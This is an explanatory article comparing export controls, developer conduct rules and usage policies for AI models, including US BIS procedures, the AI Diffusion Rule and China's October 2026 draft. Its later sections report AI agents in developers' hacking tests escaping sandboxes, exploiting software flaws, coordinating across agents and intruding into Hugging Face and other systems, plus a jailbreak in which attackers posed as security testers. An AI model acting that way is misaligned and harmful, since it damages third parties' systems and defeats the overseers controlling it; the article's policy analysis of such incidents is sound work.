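# Export controls on AI models, compared with rules on developers and usage policies

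## What export controls, conduct rules and usage policies are

An export control on an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a legal requirement to get a government's permission before sending the model abroad or releasing it to foreign persons. Two other instruments can also limit the harm a model does. A conduct rule is a law or public commitment on how a developer must build, test, secure, report on or release its models, whoever the users are. A usage policy is the contract or licence terms in which a developer states who may use its model and for what.

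Governments have long controlled exports of machine tools, chemicals and computer chips. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed the first export controls on AI models in everyday use, covering two models made by the American developer Anthropic. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, called the step unprecedented.

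### What a model consists of and how people get at it

Most of what an AI model can do comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, a developer runs data through the model and adjusts the weights until the model's answers improve. The architecture is the plan by which a computer combines these numbers. Weights and architecture together make a complete working model, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is a rough measure of a model's scale. Lawmakers often base thresholds on it because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do.

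Developers usually add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse some requests or filtering its answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past them. A developer can make two products from one set of weights by varying the safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a smaller group with some of those safeguards lifted. A rule that names "the model" therefore needs to specify whether it means the weights or the product with its safeguards.

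People can access a model in three ways. One is to hold a copy of its weights. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without going through its developer, train it further and remove its safeguards. The developer has no reliable way to take the copy back. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model.

Hosted access means using a model that stays on the provider's servers. The user sends a prompt through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and gets a reply. The user never sees the weights, architecture or source code, according to Harvard Law Review, and the provider can refuse a request or close the account. A company can be using a hosted model, even a controlled one, without realizing it or having chosen it. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that sales platforms, coding tools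 and automated agents may call a model in the background, and that some switch to the newest model automatically.

The third way is through outputs, meaning the text, code or images that a model returns. A person with no account can get these from someone who has one. A single answer reveals little about the model, but a very large number can be used for distillation, which is training one model on another's answers to copy its capability without the weights.

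### Three instruments compared

Suppose a model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, which means it can also help people break into computers. Under an export control, the developer might need a licence to provide it to a company in Shanghai, but could provide it immediately to an American in Ohio, even one with malicious intent. A conduct rule would apply regardless of the customer. It would require the developer, for example, to measure the dangerous ability or protect the weights from theft. A usage policy could allow both customers to use the model but forbid them to attack other people's systems.

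The penalties differ as much as the obligations. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on goods and technology with both civil and military uses. BIS's *Penalties* lists a criminal maximum of 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. The civil maximum, as of January 2025, is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also deny a violator its export privileges, which makes it unlawful for anyone else to take part in a controlled export with that violator. A company that depends on selling American technology abroad could lose more from this denial than from the fine.

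The "twice the value" formula produces the large penalties. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* records a $252 million penalty in February 2026 against Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, and describes it as the statutory maximum, which implies shipments worth about $126 million. An administration official quoted in Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* still considered the financial penalties too small to deter.

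A binding conduct rule, such as the European Union's AI Act, is enforced through the fines and orders set out in its text. Breaking a voluntary commitment brings no fine unless another law, such as one against misleading the public, makes it punishable. A developer enforces its own usage policy by closing the customer's account or suing for breach of contract. If the customer already has the model's weights, closing the account does not stop them from using the model, so the developer can only sue.

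| | Export control | Conduct rule | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter decided | Who may receive the model | How the developer must behave | What the customer may do |
| Issuer | A government (in the United States, mainly BIS) | A legislature or regulator, or a developer making a public commitment | The developer |
| Directly bound | The exporter, and anyone who later passes the item on | The developer | The customer or licensee |
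| Trigger | A controlled item leaves the country or reaches a foreign person, the exporter knows of a forbidden use, or BIS gives notice | Building or releasing a model that the rule covers, often one above a compute threshold | Accepting the terms, then using the model against them |
| On breach | Prison, criminal and civil fines, loss of export privileges | Regulatory fines and orders; for a voluntary commitment, often only loss of reputation | Loss of the account, a contract or licence claim |

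### The American export control system

BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act authorises the Commerce Department to keep a list of controlled items and require licences to export them. It also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for comments. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on the day it was published.

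The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the detailed rules that BIS issues under ECRA. *Part 734*, which defines their scope, covers everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made goods that contain American content or derive from American technology or software. It excludes published information and software, with some exceptions. An item that is "subject to the EAR" is within BIS's jurisdiction but does not necessarily need a licence, and determining whether it does is most of the work.

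Whether an item needs a licence depends largely on its destination and its entry on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which identifies the item and the government's reasons for controlling it. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99 and can often be exported without a licence.

BIS's export controls cover sending an item out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another (a reexport) and changing its user or use within a foreign country (an in-country transfer). They also cover releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States (a deemed export), which the EAR treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, broadly, any individual who is not a US citizen, permanent resident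 or protected person (a status that covers refugees, among others), or any entity not organised under US law.

*Technology Definitions*, an extract from the EAR by the Pentagon agency DTSA, defines "technology" narrowly too, as information necessary for developing, producing, using or repairing an item. A release happens when a foreign person learns such information or sees source code, through inspection or conversation. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form in which software normally runs. These rules fit a blueprint shown to a visiting engineer fairly well, but lawyers dispute whether they fit a hosted model's reply.

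### An ordinary licence, step by step

For example, an American company might want to ship Nvidia H200 chips, which are used to train and run AI models, from the United States to a data centre in China. It would follow the steps BIS publishes for exporters, which are roughly as follows.

**Item.** The chips are in the United States, so they are subject to the EAR. The company then finds their entry, which for advanced AI chips is ECCN 3A090. An exporter who is unsure can ask BIS for a classification. BIS commits to answering within 14 days in *Part 750* of the EAR, which covers how applications are processed.

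For most items, the exporter looks up the destination country and the reason for control on a chart, where an X means a licence is required. A separate section for advanced chips, under the heading of regional stability, requires a licence for exports to China.

**End user.** The company checks the buyer and the other parties against the government's screening lists. The best known is the Entity List, which names parties that the government reasonably believes are involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against US national security or foreign policy. If a party is listed, the company may need a licence even for EAR99 goods.

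**End use.** An export can also need a licence because of what the buyer will do with the item. Under the EAR, an exporter who knows that an item will help make chemical or biological weapons needs a licence for any destination, according to BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls*. *EAR Part 744*, a set of BIS training slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, calls such rules catch-all controls because they cover items that would not need a licence under the list and the chart.

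The EAR has exceptions that allow some exports without an individual licence. Each has its own conditions, and the exporter must judge whether the shipment meets them. Suppose none applies to the H200s.

The company applies for a licence, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy for the item. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed H200 exports to China under a presumption of denial. It then moved chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth to case-by-case review, provided the applicant certifies that it meets several conditions. For example, total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

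BIS has nine days for an initial review, after which it can refer the application to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats silence as no objection. A disagreement can go through three interagency bodies and then to the president. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, which excludes time spent on some steps, such as checking the buyer abroad. BIS says it handled about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. A popular hosted model can gain more users than that in a day, so the number of applications would make it hard to license each user individually, even without any legal obstacles.

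A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. It also typically sets quantities and an expiry date, according to National Law Review. A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the start.

### Control by letter

BIS can also require a licence without using the list or publishing a rule, by sending a company an is-informed letter that names the transactions needing one. According to the law firm Venable (2024), the letter says which items or activities it covers and how BIS will review applications, from case by case to a presumption of denial, and a recipient who goes ahead without a licence violates the EAR. BIS's rules for end-use controls require even goods already on their way to be stopped.

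Is-informed letters are attractive because they are fast. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that BIS sent them to chip companies in 2022, before the October rule that put similar limits on the whole industry. A lawyer quoted there saw drawbacks in that the items are not on the control list and the treatment is unequal. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was also an is-informed letter.

### Where the categories blur

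The EAR also restricts what people do, even when no American item is involved. Section 744.6, published in the eCFR as *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, forbids US persons to "support", without a licence, certain weapons programmes, or military-intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia. Support includes any contract, service or job that the person knows may assist such a programme or body. An American consultant who helped a Chinese military-intelligence unit adapt a French open-weight model would probably need a licence, even if the consultant supplied only advice.

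This section also has its own definition of a US person, which, according to Tongele and colleagues, includes anyone located in the United States, regardless of nationality. So an Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle is a foreign person when a colleague shows the engineer controlled source code, but a US person when the engineer does consulting work for a client abroad.

Licence conditions can also combine export controls with usage policies. Under the H200 rule, BIS requires the Chinese recipient to screen its own customers and to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users located in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. To receive the hardware, a data centre in China therefore has to adopt what amounts to a usage policy, on terms set by BIS.

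## Deciding which risk to reduce and whose behaviour must change

A model can cause harm in several ways, and a restriction that prevents one may not prevent the others. Before choosing a restriction, a drafter needs to trace the steps from the developer's servers to the victim and find someone along the way whose behaviour a rule could still change. A developer with offices, staff and customers to lose will probably follow a rule that a thief or a hostile intelligence service would probably ignore.

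This section follows five routes and asks four questions about each:

- Does nationality or location separate dangerous users from harmless ones? If it doesn't, a rule based on either will shut out harmless people and let dangerous ones in.
- Is there a transfer to stop? An export control needs something to pass from one party to another.
- Can the developer see the act? A developer can refuse or report only what it can observe.
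- Does the harm arise before or after release? A check at the moment of release comes too late for anything that happens in the laboratory.

| Route to harm | Nationality or location separates users? | Transfer to stop? | Visible to the developer? | Before or after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state uses a model for cyber operations | Partly | Yes, of access or weights | Yes if hosted, no if the state holds the weights | Mostly after |
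| A criminal at home does the same | No | None across a border | Yes if hosted, though the purpose may be unclear | Mostly after |
| Someone steals the weights | Poorly | Yes, but a secret one | Perhaps during the theft, not afterwards | Either |
| A rival copies capability through queries | Partly | Many small ones | Yes, if the developer compares accounts | Once outsiders have access |
| A model causes harm in its developer's tests | No | None needed | Yes, if the developer is watching | Often before |

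### A foreign state uses a model for cyber operations

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The group got past Claude's safeguards partly by posing as a security company doing legitimate tests. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, so the group had also bypassed a location restriction.

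Nationality is of some use here, since most people who work for a foreign intelligence service are foreign, but it is a poor guide to whether any single customer is dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has 10 million users abroad, of whom 1,000 are dangerous, and 10 million at home, of whom 500 are. Blocking everyone abroad removes two thirds of the dangerous users, but 9,999 of every 10,000 people blocked are harmless, and the 500 dangerous users at home keep their access. The two-thirds figure also assumes that nobody abroad can pass for a domestic customer, which is the first thing a competent intelligence service would try.

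The transfer in this case was access to the hosted model. Anthropic could also see the prompts, which allowed it to find the campaign and close the accounts. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer could not have seen the prompts or cut off access by closing accounts.

### A criminal at home does the same

Profit-seeking criminals and state-backed attackers use AI models for much the same work. According to ThreatCluster's *Rise in AI Model Theft and Misuse by Threat Actors*, Google's threat intelligence group found both using generative AI to research targets, write deceptive messages and develop malicious software.

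In February 2025, Japanese police announced the arrest of three teenagers suspected of breaking into the systems of Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese phone company, with a program they had improved using ChatGPT. The Japanese government could not have used nationality to single out the suspects, because they shared it with nearly all of ChatGPT's harmless users in Japan. The US government would have counted them as foreign users, but an export control broad enough to stop them would have had to cover the population of Japan, a close ally, and a teenager in the United States could still have done the same thing to an American company.

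What a user does with a model also does not reliably separate malicious users from legitimate ones. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a break-in by security researchers, whose job is to find such weaknesses. A developer that sees the researchers' prompts may not be able to tell them from a criminal's.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem in July 2026 while investigating an attack on its own servers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it tried to use hosted models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. The safeguards had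 delayed the victim's investigation, while no usage policy had bound the attacker. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a model of their own ready before an attack, but it did not conclude that hosted models should have no safeguards.

### Someone steals the weights

No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its weights in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence on weight theft comes from cases that fall short of a confirmed one.

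The nearest conviction to one for stealing model weights is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that a jury found in January 2026 that Ding had taken hundreds of confidential documents about AI chip technology to build a startup in China. Federal prosecutors have also charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential talk about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. Outsiders have stolen from AI companies too. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that criminals took datasets and other AI-related data from Fireworks, which supplies AI systems to businesses.

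Unauthorised use of a hosted model is a lesser problem than theft of a copy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that in April 2026 a handful of people in a private online chat group got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model by guessing where it was. There is no report that they took a copy, and without one they could use the model only through a connection that Anthropic could cut.

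Theft is the clearest kind of transfer, since a large file leaves the developer's systems. But export controls add little protection against it, because thieves don't apply for licences and stealing trade secrets is already a crime. A rule keeping foreign staff away from weights, which the Ding case might prompt, would exclude many harmless engineers and do nothing about an American insider or a remote intruder.

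The developer's behaviour is easier to change. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes reducing the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default. Anthropic also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Precautions like these need to start well before release, because a model is worth stealing as soon as it works.

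### A rival copies capability through queries

In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to International Business Times UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). This kind of extraction, called distillation, requires only a model's answers, so a rule that protects only the weights would not cover it.

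Restricting access by location helps somewhat if the rivals a government worries about are in one country, but a company there can buy access through someone elsewhere. Each answer that crosses the border may be harmless by itself. The developer sees every query, but can recognise copying of the model only by comparing many queries, often across accounts. The harm can begin as soon as outsiders have access, even before the developer opens the model to the public.

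### A model causes harm during its developer's own testing

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, usually in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from real systems. They often turn off some safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models in such tests had reached other companies' systems.

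Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure, but the company did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company was running agents, models that carry out long series of actions on their own, through a hacking test of 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck began to look for the answers elsewhere. They exploited previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet and shared discoveries with agents that were supposed to be working separately. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the intrusion, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its main models, also took part.

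Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first recovered action to 9 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. The activity lasted about four and a half days, two and a half of them inside Hugging Face, and included some 17,600 recorded actions. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how serious the problem was.

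The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Hugging Face first assessed that they had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and it found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, taken over a test application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

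OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake at Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of anything. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful code that a model had put online ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

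The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected anything. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from so few cases.

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) said that the UK government's AI Security Institute had identified 19 events in which models from two developers went beyond the limits of a test. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) covered an allegation that thousands of OpenAI agents had taken control of a German website in May. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents had escaped control more than 80 times, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging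 Face* (2026).

No customer, foreign or American, took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so OpenAI had no user's nationality to check and no sale for which to seek a licence. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), an opinion piece, argues that a human who did the same would have committed a felony. But criminal law deters people, and no person had ordered this attack. A rule could have changed only the behaviour of the people who designed the tests, watched them and had the power to stop them.

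OpenAI was also already using automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It later concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Several existing rules missed these events because they focus on release or on other kinds of harm. Large developers had agreed to show new models to the US authorities before releasing them, but DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that this voluntary arrangement would not stop a model in testing. DW also reported that OpenAI had delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request over national security fears. The intrusion happened in the same month as the launch. California's law on the most advanced models did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, according to KQED's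 *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act exempts research, which may complicate the formal investigations that the European Commission is preparing.

A drafter could make the opposite mistake and treat the testing incidents as a problem of foreign access, because the British institute is a foreign body and was using American models with some safeguards switched off. Banning such arrangements would have prevented the events in the institute's tests, but it would also have ended its independent checks on those models, and it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face.

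## Defining what is controlled: weights, access, outputs or know-how

Once a government has decided whose use of a model to limit, it must define what the limit covers. Suppose an American developer opens an office in Singapore. It might copy the model's weights to a server there, give local staff access to a server in Ohio, email the model's outputs to a customer, and send an engineer to pass on the know-how behind the model's training. A rule that covers only one of these leaves the other three unrestricted.

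### Four things a control can name

Weights are the easiest of the four to define because they are a file that is either on a given server or not, and the developer has records of how it made them. A control on weights applies when a developer sells a copy or installs one abroad, and it guards against losing control of a copy, which is the hardest loss to undo. It does not apply to people who use the model over the internet, such as the hackers whose campaign Anthropic reported in 2025.

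A definition of controlled weights has to cover altered copies. A buyer can train the weights further, or round them so that the model needs less memory. Either change alters nearly every number in the file but leaves the model able to do much the same things. The definition also has to set how much further training turns the weights into a new model.

A control on access covers foreign users who never receive a file, so its drafter has to define who has access. For example, a hospital in Toronto might use software from a Boston company that sends notes to a hosted model to be summarized. The hospital has no account with the model's developer, which sees only the Boston company. If the rule covers only account holders, anyone abroad can avoid it by buying from an American intermediary. If it covers everyone whose prompts reach the model, the developer has to find out who its customers' customers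 are. Neither version affects someone who already has the weights.

A government that wants to control outputs has to choose between limiting their content and limiting their volume. A content rule would restrict certain kinds of answer, such as working code for breaking into a certain industrial system. The developer would have to classify each reply before sending it, and would sometimes block a defender, as happened to Hugging Face when it tried to analyse the attack on its own servers. A volume rule would work better against distillation, but if the limit were a million answers per customer, a rival that wanted two million could take 10,000 through each of 200 accounts. The drafter also has to say whether commands count as outputs, since an agent that breaks into a server sends commands to that server and perhaps nothing to the customer.

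Know-how is what engineers understand about making a model, such as which data to use, how to keep thousands of chips working together and which methods failed. Someone who has it can build the next model, whereas stolen weights go out of date. The documents Linwei Ding took from Google contained know-how about chips, which a rule limited to weights would not have covered. Controls on know-how are hard to enforce because much of it is in people's heads. A government can see the sale of a company more easily than what an engineer tells a new employer.

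### The American AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended, BIS announced a control-list entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. The E is BIS's code for technology, so the entry put weights in the same legal category as blueprints. The entry was part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which also extended the controls on advanced chips.

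BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) sets out the main tests for whether model weights were controlled. The control covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It excluded open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, even one above the compute threshold.

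The licence requirement applied worldwide, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or in certain allied and partner countries. These companies could deploy controlled weights without a licence anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries, which include China. BIS also planned security conditions for storing the most advanced models.

The American developer of a hypothetical model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and stronger than any open model, could have run it in its own data centre in Brazil without a licence. It would have needed a licence to install the weights in China, or to give them to an Indian company to run, because India was outside the favoured group. Entry 4E091 would not have stopped the developer from answering prompts from all three countries on a server in Ohio, because no weights would have moved. The developer could also have published the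 weights for anyone to download.

That last result looks perverse, since the developer needed permission to give the file to one company but could publish it for everyone without any. It can be defended on the grounds that published information generally falls outside the EAR anyway, and that a developer with billions of dollars invested in a closed model has its own reasons not to give it away. But the second point is a guess about business strategy, and the strength of the definition depended on that guess being right.

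The exclusion for weaker closed models has a better rationale, since a licence requirement denies buyers little if they can download a stronger model. But it would also have let foreign developers decide how much the American control covered. In July 2026, Alibaba said that its new model Qwen3.8 was second only to Anthropic's Fable 5 and that it would soon release the weights, according to 网易智能's *阿里放出2.4万亿参数模型* (2026). If Alibaba's ranking was right and the AI Diffusion Rule had been in force, the release would have exempted every American closed model except the one behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

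An exporter would also have needed a way to tell which of two models was "less powerful", and BIS's announcement did not include one. If one model is better at chemistry and the other at programming, the answer depends on which ability worries the government.

BIS never enforced the rule. Although it took effect on 13 January 2025, companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, and BIS announced that month that it would rescind the rule. BIS formally did so only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also limits the remote use of advanced chips by companies from China and some other countries. For about 18 months, the regulations therefore still contained a control on weights that BIS had said it would remove. When BIS wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, it was not enforcing any list entry for model weights.

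### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed additions to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. 证券时报's *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟修订，增列三大领域40项技术* contains the text of their Announcement No. 48 and the commerce ministry's answers to questions about it. The draft lists 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Companies could not export the prohibited ones and would need a licence to export the restricted ones.

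The thresholds are in an annex, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through item by item. Entry 266504X would restrict a large AI model that meets any one of these tests:

- The developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

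The compute threshold is the same as the American one, but the alternative tests make the Chinese definition wider. Under the ranking test, a model can stop being restricted without any change in what it can do. If it is ninth in the world on Monday and rivals release three better models by Friday, it drops to twelfth, and its developer can export it freely as long as it is below the other two thresholds. BIS's exclusion also depended on other developers' models, but the test was whether a foreign buyer could already download a stronger one. A place in the top ten measures a lead over competitors, so the ten best models would stay restricted even if all ten were harmless. Evaluations also rank models differently, so an exporter near the boundary would have to guess which evaluations the ministry would use.

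Other entries apply regardless of a model's size. The draft would prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". Both categories come from Chinese data security law. The draft would also prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict the export of technology for finding software flaws with AI. The last two entries define technology by its function, which works for a specialised tool. But a general model that writes good code can do both, though its developer may not have built it for either purpose.

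Whether an export has taken place depends on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, as the ministry's spokesperson explained in the Xinhua report by 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. The spokesperson applied this to the usual ways of selling a model abroad:

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online business software | Outside the control |
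| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the control |
| Technology already public through open-source release or papers | Outside the control |
| New open-source release | Covered, with automatic licensing |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Covered, and automatic licensing may apply |
| Other local installation abroad | Covered, with an ordinary licence |

Under automatic licensing, the exporter must still file, but the ministry expects to approve almost immediately. New open-source releases are therefore not exempt, as Token Runner points out. The American rule required no permission to publish weights, whereas the Chinese draft would at least give the ministry notice before a release, the only time it could still object.

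Qwen3.8 shows how one model could pass through several of these categories. Alibaba first offered a preview on its own cloud and promised to release the weights later. If the draft had been in force, Alibaba could have served the preview to foreign users without a licence, because they would have received only answers. Releasing the weights would have counted as an export subject to automatic licensing. Once the weights were public, anyone could have sent copies abroad without involving the ministry.

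The ministries name no models, but a Chinese magazine journalist, 荣 (2026), applies the thresholds to four in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. 荣 writes that Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, which is below the parameter threshold, but it would meet the ranking test. 荣 expects the draft to affect only ERNIE 5.0 in practice, because it is the only closed model of the four and versions of the others are already public.

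The draft is easier to understand as a control on know-how and ownership than on use. Transfers that let a foreign company run, own or rebuild the technology would need permission, but a foreign hacker could still query the best Chinese models through an API. 荣 traces this to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators used a foreign investment review to block the sale in April 2026, and Manus said in August that it would remain independent. With a technology catalogue, a company would know before signing anything which assets it cannot freely sell.

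The part of the announcement that already applies reflects the same concern. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology in the annex, including exports already under way. The requirement covers transfers of ownership abroad, licences for use abroad, and changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. An exporter decides for itself whether its technology is in the annex, then reports the parties, destination, intended use and expected value.

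The Chinese developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, so at least one company has treated publishing weights as an export. Registration is not a licence, and the licensing rules had not yet begun, although the headline of Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, might suggest otherwise. Comments were open until 15 November, and Token Runner found no final catalogue on the ministry's pages on 28 October.

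### Counting operations

Both governments chose 10^26 operations, and a developer can estimate its position with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of about six.

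A model with 1 trillion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold of 10^26. The model would cross the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, and with 20 trillion the total is 1.2 × 10^26. A rule has to define how operations are counted, because a developer that counted each multiplication and addition together as one operation would halve the second total to 6 × 10^25 and conclude that it needed no licence.

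The formula needs an adjustment for a common design called a mixture of experts. The developer divides much of the model into groups of parameters, and the model uses only a few groups for each token. Compute depends on the active parameters, the ones in use for a given token. In applying the Chinese size test, 荣 uses the total. The two can differ greatly, as these invented models show:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Over 10^26? | Over 2 trillion parameters? |
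|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^25 | No | No |
| B | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| C | 2.4 trillion | 100 billion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| D | 2.4 trillion | 800 billion | 30 trillion | 1.44 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Model C has the same total size as Qwen3.8, but its developer trained it with less than a fifth of the American rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. The Chinese draft would restrict the model, although the American rule would not have covered it. A model of that size trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 556 billion active parameters, nearly a quarter of its total, to reach the American threshold.

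The parameter test is easier for an inspector to check than the compute test. Anyone who has the model file can count its parameters, but the file does not show how many tokens the model was trained on, so the compute figure depends on the developer's records or on evidence about the chips it used. However, a developer can get a finished model below 2 trillion parameters by removing parts that do little, which does not reduce the compute already used to train it.

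### Why compute is a poor proxy for danger

Compute is also useful to lawmakers because, besides being known early, it can be checked against the bill for chips and electricity, and nobody can reduce it by making a model do badly on a test. A high threshold exempts nearly every company, because few can afford that much training. But compute measures how much work went into a model, and the government wants to know what the model can do.

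The two diverge most in distillation. Suppose a company takes an open-weight model with 100 billion active parameters and trains it on 10 billion tokens of answers from a much stronger model. By the formula, this takes 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The copy probably won't match the stronger model at everything, but it may come close at one skill, such as finding flaws in software, and that can be enough to make it dangerous. A drafter could also count the compute used to train the open model, and even the compute used to train the stronger one. But the company doing the copying may not know how much compute the stronger model took, and that model's owner has no reason to disclose it.

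Post-training causes a related problem. In this stage, which follows the main training run, developers train a model on selected examples or reward it for succeeding at practice tasks. This can make the model much better at programming or hacking while using a small share of the total compute. It can also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests, which changes the risk but hardly changes the compute count. The formula is less reliable here as well, because the model produces many practice attempts that use compute but that its developer never trains on. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an extreme case, since they share one set of weights and so have the same compute figure, whatever safeguards Anthropic puts around them.

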